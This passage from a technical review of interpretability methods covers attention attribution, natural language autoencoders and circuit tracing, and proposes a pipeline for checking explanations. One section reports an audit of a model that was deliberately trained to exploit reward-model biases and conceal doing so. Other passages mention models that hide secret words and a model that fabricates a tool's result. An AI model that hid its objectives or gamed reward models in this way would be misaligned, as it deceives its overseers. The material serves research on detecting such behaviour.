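A signal is whatever one earlier component writes into one channel. The method ranks signals by their effect on the attention weight and removes them, starting with the largest, until the weight falls below a threshold. It recalculates softmax after each removal, so it accounts for competing keys, unlike a list of contributions to one score.

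A language model then writes a description of each signal based on other texts in which the signal is strong. Franco and colleagues count a signal as interpretable if a judge model accepts the description significantly more often for texts where the signal is strong than for random texts. On sentences that require the model to choose between two names, 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small met this standard, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Meeting the standard shows that a description does better than chance, but not that it is precise.

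Two of the published descriptions differ greatly in precision. GPT-2 Small completes "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to" with "Kelly". The head that copies the name receives a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the answer is the first of the two names, the same head receives signals with descriptions such as "structural or sequence-completing token". The first description would be wrong if the signal were just as strong on the first name, but it is hard to think of a result that would contradict the second description.

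In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, the words come first. The researchers choose a property, such as the category of an item, and collect queries *q* with two kinds of keys *k*. One kind matches the query on that property and the other doesn't, while everything else stays the same. They then subtract one average from the other:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\left[q^{T}k \mid \text{match}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[q^{T}k \mid \text{mismatch}\right]$$

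Anything unrelated to the chosen property appears in both averages and cancels out. The main directions of ΔC form a small subspace on the query side and another on the key side. The method treats this pair of subspaces as one attention feature.

In a small trained model with two known properties, exchanging two keys' coordinates in the recovered subspaces moved all the attention from one token to the other. Exchanging them in random subspaces of the same size had much less effect. The method was less reliable when the head had too few dimensions to store both properties separately. It also identified subspaces for categories of items in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct.

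People choose the property, so the label is readable from the start. But the method can't find a property that nobody thought to test, and it doesn't describe what the head copies once it attends.

### A rule, a label and a free-text explanation

The web-address feature is simple enough that the table can use it to compare three kinds of description. The rule comes from Friedman and colleagues, and the label and the free text are invented. The free text is the kind of explanation an NLA might give for the whole activation at "com".

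| Description | What it predicts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: "://" then "com", unless "twitter" is present | Whether the feature is active at a given token | The feature is silent where the pattern occurs without "twitter", or active where "twitter" is present |
| Label: "end of a web address" | The feature is active at the end of any web address | The feature is silent at the end of some web address |
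| Free text: "A link has just ended, and a new line is likely to follow." | The activation contains information about a link and about what comes next | Evidence from probes or interventions that this information is missing |

The Twitter address is already a counterexample to the label, though someone could defend the label as roughly right. The label and the rule also differ in their predictions for two other inputs. At the end of an address in "org", the label predicts that the feature is active, while the rule gives no reason to expect it. If a text contains a web address and later mentions "the dot com boom", the rule predicts activity at the later "com" and the label doesn't. The test requires the feature's full list of rules, since a lower-ranked one might cover "org".

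The free text is harder to test against this feature. It could be true at both addresses, even though the feature is active at only one, because the activation contains much more than one head's output. The feature is also in the first layer, while NLAs read activations from much later in the model.

A routing claim would be easier to check, for example if the explanation also included the claim that the model recognised the link from the "://". Based on the rule, one could test this by replacing "://" with other characters and checking whether the feature stops activating at "com". If it did, this would support the claim for one head. The model might still recognise the link through other heads, from the "www" or the dots, so the explanation as a whole could be correct even if the test failed.

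## Automated pipelines from transcript to checked explanation

A researcher can test one claim about "://" by hand, but an audit of a long transcript would produce thousands of claims. Researchers have separately built agents that investigate a model by reading NLA explanations and software that traces and labels circuits with little human help. Nobody seems to have published a system that uses the circuit software to check sentences from the explanations, so the joint pipeline below is a proposal.

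### An agent that audits a misaligned model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether NLA explanations help an agent find out why a model misbehaves. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to please reward models, which score a model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study that supposedly found 52 preferences shared by all reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of these preferences and hide that it was doing so.

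The auditing agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the target, and in some runs it could also use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the target's training data. The researchers trained the NLA and the SAE on generic text that didn't include the invented documents. The agent won if its final report established that the target knew of its biases as a documented phenomenon, for example by naming the Oxford study, but a list of odd behaviours wasn't enough. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a rubric that two of the researchers had tuned on 22 reports they graded themselves.

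According to Anthropic's summary, agents without access to the training data won 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA across the response, and found phrases such as "known reward model biases". These phrases appeared most often at the token that opens the assistant's turn.

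SAEs did not reliably raise the win rate in any configuration. They gave the agent features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of reward-model bias. In an earlier audit of the same target, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the target's own data and failed with one trained without the invented documents.

NLAs also raised the win rate for agents that could search all of the training data, but they didn't help agents that could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents. The pretraining-only agents often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately. They did better than the agents with all the data, which mostly searched the later training stages.

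The NLA therefore helped most when agents couldn't search or searched in the wrong place. Even so, agents that relied on it without training data failed at least 85% of the time, and NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found. The researchers had also added a clause to the rubric to credit evidence from the target's internals, which the older rubric had undercounted. The change is reasonable, but it may have helped agents with an NLA more than agents that relied on search.

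The source of the phrase "known reward model biases" is also unclear. The AV began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its own weights contained traces of the invented documents. It could have decoded "chocolate in a recipe" from the activation and added the rest from its own weights. That may not matter to an auditor, because the information is in the target's weights either way, but the phrase would then be wrong as a content claim about that token. One result counts against this explanation, because NLAs trained at a later layer often produced text that mentioned specific biases but not reward models. If the AV's weights were supplying the idea, we would expect it to appear at both layers.

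*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) gives cleaner evidence that an AV can read something it doesn't already know. The paper applied released verbalizers to fine-tuned copies of four open models. Each copy hinted at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it, and the verbalizers had never been trained on the copies. Where the text was identical for all three words, the explanations named the copy's own word at 12 to 25% of positions and another copy's word at 2.8% at most, a difference that the text alone can't explain.

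The agent in the auditing experiment had no tool for inspecting attention patterns. It could learn that the target model linked chocolate to reward-model bias, but not which earlier tokens had contributed that link at the position the agent was reading.

### Software for tracing circuits

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source library for building the attribution graphs that Ameisen and colleagues introduced. Given a single prompt, the library traces back by default from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if those cover 95% of the probability. It then prunes the graph and displays it for labelling. It works on models of up to 14 billion parameters, while earlier open-source work had stopped at 2 billion. Anyone can trace Gemma-2 2B or Qwen-3 4B in a browser on Neuronpedia, without writing code.

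The library also supports interventions. Hanna and colleagues repeated the Dallas experiment on Gemma-2 2B, multiplying the "Texas" features by −4 and setting the "California" features to ten times their original value. The model's top answer changed from "Austin" (probability 0.44) to "Sacramento" (0.30). Changes this large show that the features can control the answer, but are weaker evidence of how much the features affect it at their normal values.

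Labelling is slow because someone has to group related features by hand. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) estimates that this takes one to two hours per graph, and uses GPT-5 mini to do it instead for about 3 to 61 cents. For 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas, the model found a group for the intermediate place, such as Texas. On 15 graphs that people had already labelled, its groups scored about as well as theirs, or slightly better, on automatic tests of readability.

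GPT-5 mini received the prompt, the model's three most likely next tokens and a description of each feature, but not where in the prompt each feature was active or which features influenced which. It could therefore group a "Texas" feature at "Dallas" with another at the last token. That would hide the step a routing claim describes, in which attention carried the information from one position to the other.

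*ADAG* (2026) makes more use of the connections by describing each group of features from the tokens that influence it and the outputs it contributes to, instead of from the passages where its features are most active. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features by how they respond to a set of related prompts. It works on finished graphs, in which the attention patterns are already frozen.

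Other researchers have tried to do without trained dictionaries. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, trace circuits directly on the neurons of the MLPs. They score a neuron *v* by comparing a prompt *x* with a contrasting prompt *x′*:

$$\text{Attr}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

Here *m* is the lead of one answer over another, for example "are" over "is" for the prompt "The parents", with "The parent" as the contrasting prompt. The researchers compute the gradient with the attention weights and other nonlinear steps frozen, which takes one backward pass for all neurons.

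In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's choice of verb form almost completely. Circuits built from the neurons' own values were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the MLP's output, where the final matrix has mixed those values together. These results weaken the case that neurons are poor units for tracing, but a small circuit isn't necessarily readable, and each neuron still needs a label.

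None of these methods explains attention scores. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) presents UNPACK, a method that partly explains them without a trained replacement model or gradients. UNPACK runs the model once, then works backwards from the predicted token's score, dividing it among the components that contributed to it. At each attention head, it separately traces the components that shaped the query, the key and the value.

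Chen and colleagues tested this on sentences in which GPT-2 Small must choose which of two names to repeat. Earlier interventions had shown that certain attention heads suppress the repeated name by changing the queries of the heads that copy a name. UNPACK found these suppressing heads in the query branch in all 300 tests, usually ranked first.

The method has two limits for checking explanations. It gives the query, key and value branches a third of the credit each, so it can't measure which mattered most. Credit also differs from causal effect. Components in the earliest layer received a lot of credit whether or not the prompt contained the task, which the researchers noticed only when they compared each prompt with a matched one that lacked the task.

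### Explanations drawn from several layers and positions

Bazzani and Mossing worked from the text side by giving the AV more input. In their multi-layer NLA for Qwen3-8B, the AV receives 28 activations from one position, spanning layers 8 to 35, while the AR still reconstructs only the layer 24 activation. This version was better at reporting concepts the researchers injected at layer 12, as expected, because an ordinary NLA doesn't receive activations from that layer.

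A further version adds one vector that summarizes the earlier positions:

$$z(t) = \sum_{s<t} p_s\,W_V\,h_{24}(s), \qquad p_s = \frac{e^{\tau c_s}}{\sum_{r<t} e^{\tau c_r}}, \qquad c_s = \cos\big(h_{24}(t),\,W_K\,h_{24}(s)\big)$$

Here $h_{24}(s)$ is the layer-24 activation at an earlier position *s*, and $p_s$ is the weight that the pooler gives it. A larger τ puts more of the weight on the positions with the highest cosines $c_s$. If three earlier positions have cosines of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, their weights are 0.42, 0.35 and 0.23 when τ is 1, but 0.88, 0.12 and almost zero when τ is 10.

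The pooler is an attention layer in the NLA, not in Qwen3-8B. The researchers trained its $W_K$, $W_V$ and τ together with the AV, so its weights reflect what helps the AV write text that the AR can use. Qwen's attention heads have different matrices and run at every layer. A large pooler weight on the first sentence shows that the explanation drew on that sentence, but not that Qwen attended to it.

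Pooling also weakens the evidence about what a particular activation contains. If an AV reads a single activation and mentions a name from the first sentence, this is some evidence that the name had reached that position, but a pooled AV could have taken the name from the first sentence's own activations. The benefit so far is modest. Pooling made the explanations more informative about when a book excerpt was written, but made little difference on the other tests.

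Bazzani and Mossing also gave the AV twelve consecutive activations without pooling them. Its explanations then copied runs of text averaging 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary NLA. A reader who already has the transcript learns little from these copies.

Their multiscale NLA is meant for long transcripts. It averages the activations in a window of *w* positions:

$$\bar{h}^{(w)}_{\ell}(t) = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=0}^{w-1}\frac{h_{\ell}(t-i)}{\lVert h_{\ell}(t-i)\rVert}$$

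In training, the window width *w* was 1 for three quarters of the examples and 4, 16, 64 or 256 for the rest. The best width depends on how long the relevant information lasts. Secret words showed up mostly at the start of the assistant's turn, so wider windows made them harder to find. In another test, a tool was broken and Qwen made up the result. Explanations were about equally likely to reveal this at any token of the made-up result, so wider windows helped until they extended beyond it.

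Averaging activations over many positions makes an explanation harder to check against attention. A routing claim is about what a head at one position read from another, and an explanation of 64 averaged positions doesn't identify at which of them the head read the information. A pipeline could use wide windows to find a suspicious passage and then explain the activation at each of its tokens separately.

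### What it costs

The NLAs for Claude models write about 500 tokens per activation. To explain every token of a 10,000-token transcript, the AV would have to write

$$10{,}000 \times 500 = 5{,}000{,}000$$

tokens, and five samples per position would bring this to 25 million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens impractical to explain in full. The released open verbalizers write about 130 tokens per activation, which would still come to 1.3 million. Windows of 16 tokens would reduce the 5 million to about 310,000.

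Training also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 in 1.5 days on two machines with eight H100 processors each. That is 576 processor-hours, not including the warm start.

The simplest way to use fewer tokens is to explain fewer positions. Torrielli and colleagues generated 4.7 million explanations of transcripts that contained either a prompt injection (text that tries to hijack the model's instructions) or something the model was concealing. On three of their four datasets, explaining 5% of the positions retained 95.8% of the success rate from explaining all of them. For the 10,000-token transcript, explaining 5% of the positions would take 500 explanations and 250,000 tokens at the Claude rate.

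A simple ranker that used only the structure of the chat, such as whether a token came from the user or the assistant, usually beat all thirteen signals from the model's computation at picking positions worth reading. Four of those signals came from attention. Torrielli and colleagues also cite Bowkis and Africa, who found that choosing positions by attention weight was no better than spacing them evenly.

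The ranker learned from labelled transcripts in which the threat always appeared in the same part of the conversation, so it could miss a threat that appeared elsewhere. An explanation also counted as a success if it was about the threat, whether or not it was true.

### A proposed joint pipeline

One case shows what a joint pipeline could add. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, and in one transcript the model replied in Russian. NLA explanations mentioned Russian well before the reply, and even before the word "vodka" in the prompt. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. They suspected faulty training data and found examples where the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not.

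The faulty data explains why the model had this tendency, but not which words in this prompt triggered it. That is a routing question, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report no attention evidence for it. The procedure in the table could answer such questions.

| Step | What exists | What is missing | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose positions | The ranker of Torrielli and colleagues | A ranker for positions where new information arrives | Skipping the position that matters |
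| Generate text | NLAs | A way for the AV to express uncertainty | Invented details |
| Extract claims | Language models that list the claims in a text | A test that the list keeps the text's meaning | Turning a vague phrase into a precise claim |
| Sort claims by kind | The split by Bazzani and Mossing into claims about the text, about what comes next, and uncheckable ones | A tested classifier for routing and computation claims | Treating a guess about causes as a content claim |
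| Predict attention | Nothing | A program that turns a sentence into positions, layers and expected effects | A prediction that almost any pattern would satisfy |
| Compute attributions | *circuit-tracer*, neuron tracing, UNPACK and QK attribution | One tool that traces both features and attention scores | Mistaking credit for causal effect |
| Intervene | Feature edits in *circuit-tracer*, and text edits through the AR | An agent that designs its own controls | Missing an effect because other heads compensate |
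| Report | Language models that grade reports | A standard format that includes failed claims | Listing only the claims that passed |

For the Russian reply, the pipeline would generate several explanations at each token around the first mention of Russian. An explanation such as "The user's first language is Russian" mixes a claim about content with a claim about what the model believes, so the extraction step should reduce it to "information about Russian is present here" and set aside the claim about belief.

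NLA explanations rarely connect a cause to its effect, so the text itself would probably contain few routing claims. The pipeline would usually have to construct them by comparing neighbouring explanations. If the explanation at one token doesn't mention Russian and the explanation at the next token does, a head may have brought that information in at the second token. The pipeline's report should label this as an inference. Because explanations are incomplete, the information may also have arrived before it was first mentioned.

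Suppose the explanation first mentions Russian at token 40, and the likely source is an unusual phrase at tokens 12 to 15 (the positions are invented). If the claim is right, some head at token 40, in a layer below the one the NLA reads, should attend to the phrase and copy something that makes "Russian" features more active. The program should record this prediction before reading any attention patterns.

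Attention weight alone would make the test too easy to pass. If a model has 1,000 heads, and each has a 1% chance of attending strongly to the phrase for unrelated reasons, about ten will do so. A better prediction includes the effect of rewriting the phrase, which should change the copied content more than rewriting a neutral phrase elsewhere in the prompt does.

The dictionaries that Hanna and colleagues listed in 2025 don't cover any of the four open models with released NLAs, which are Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. They cover Gemma-2 2B, small Llama models and the Qwen-3 models up to 14 billion parameters. Outside researchers could train an NLA for Qwen3-8B with the code that Bazzani and Mossing released, since *circuit-tracer* already supports that model. They could instead trace neurons in a model that already has an NLA, but they would then have to label the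 neurons.

To intervene, the pipeline would remove what the suspected heads copy from the phrase to token 40, then regenerate the explanation and the reply. If Russian disappears from both, the claim has strong support. If it disappears from the explanation but the model still answers in Russian, the route supplied what the NLA detected, but the reply didn't depend on it. If the reply switches to English but the explanation still mentions Russian, the route matters for the reply, but the mention must have another source, which could be the AV itself.

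The final report should list every claim the pipeline considered, including those that failed and those it couldn't test. If the pipeline tests 200 false claims with a procedure that wrongly passes 5% of them, ten will pass, and a report that lists only those ten will make them look like discoveries.

Such a pipeline should recover a known route before anyone relies on it. The five heads that Ma and Rui found in Gemma-3-27B would make a good first test, since they carry rhyme information from the last word of a line to the newline. Given only an explanation of the newline, the pipeline should predict that the rhyme came from the last word, find most of those heads, and show that changing only the top three has almost no effect. The released NLA reads layer 41, above the layers where this transfer happens, so its explanation could mention the rhyme.

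### Models that answer questions about a computation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues hope that much of this work will eventually become unnecessary. They imagine general activation language models, which would translate between text and activations in both directions and learn many tasks besides reconstruction. A researcher could ask which earlier tokens shaped a representation, or what effect replacing an activation would have, and get an answer in words without anyone running a patching experiment.

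*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) includes questions about the results of patching. Each question describes inserting a feature at a given layer and token of a text, and the explaining model has to say whether the output would stay the same or, if not, which token it would change to. Researchers can run each patch to get the right answer, so training can reward accuracy directly, which NLA training can't do. The paper also includes data on input ablations, which remove part of the input. These are more relevant to which tokens mattered, but they don't identify the route by which a token affected the output, because a removed word could have acted through any later position.

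A single activation may not show which earlier tokens its information came from. "Russian" could reach token 40 from a name, a place or a turn of phrase, and the resulting activations might be nearly identical. A model given only that activation would have to guess the source. Given the whole prompt, it could guess better, but it would be inferring the source from the text, as any good reader could. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a similar lack of information could explain why NLAs didn't help predict the effects of prompt edits.

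The answers would also need checking, and high scores on an easier task can't replace that. Denamganaï cites an early result from Chalnev, whose reconstructor could pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates from its description 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that translating activations into text and back worked, not that the descriptions were good, and simple linear probes classified the same activations more accurately. Šekrst and Geld would expect this, since a text can identify an activation without explaining it.

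Questions about patching are easier to check than questions about belief, because researchers can run the experiment. If a model answered 10,000 such questions, they could run a random 400 of the patches. If 90% of the answers they checked were right, the accuracy on all 10,000 would probably be within three percentage points of 90%. But researchers would learn little from this about any one answer. An auditor is most interested in rare and unusual behaviour, where a model trained on ordinary cases is most likely to be wrong, and would still have to run the patch to check those answers.

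Training a model to identify which tokens "shaped" a representation also requires a definition of "shaped". The tokens with the most attention weight, the tokens that contributed the largest vectors, and the tokens whose removal would change the representation most can be three different sets. Whoever trains the model has to choose one of these sets as the right answer, and users need to know which one was chosen.
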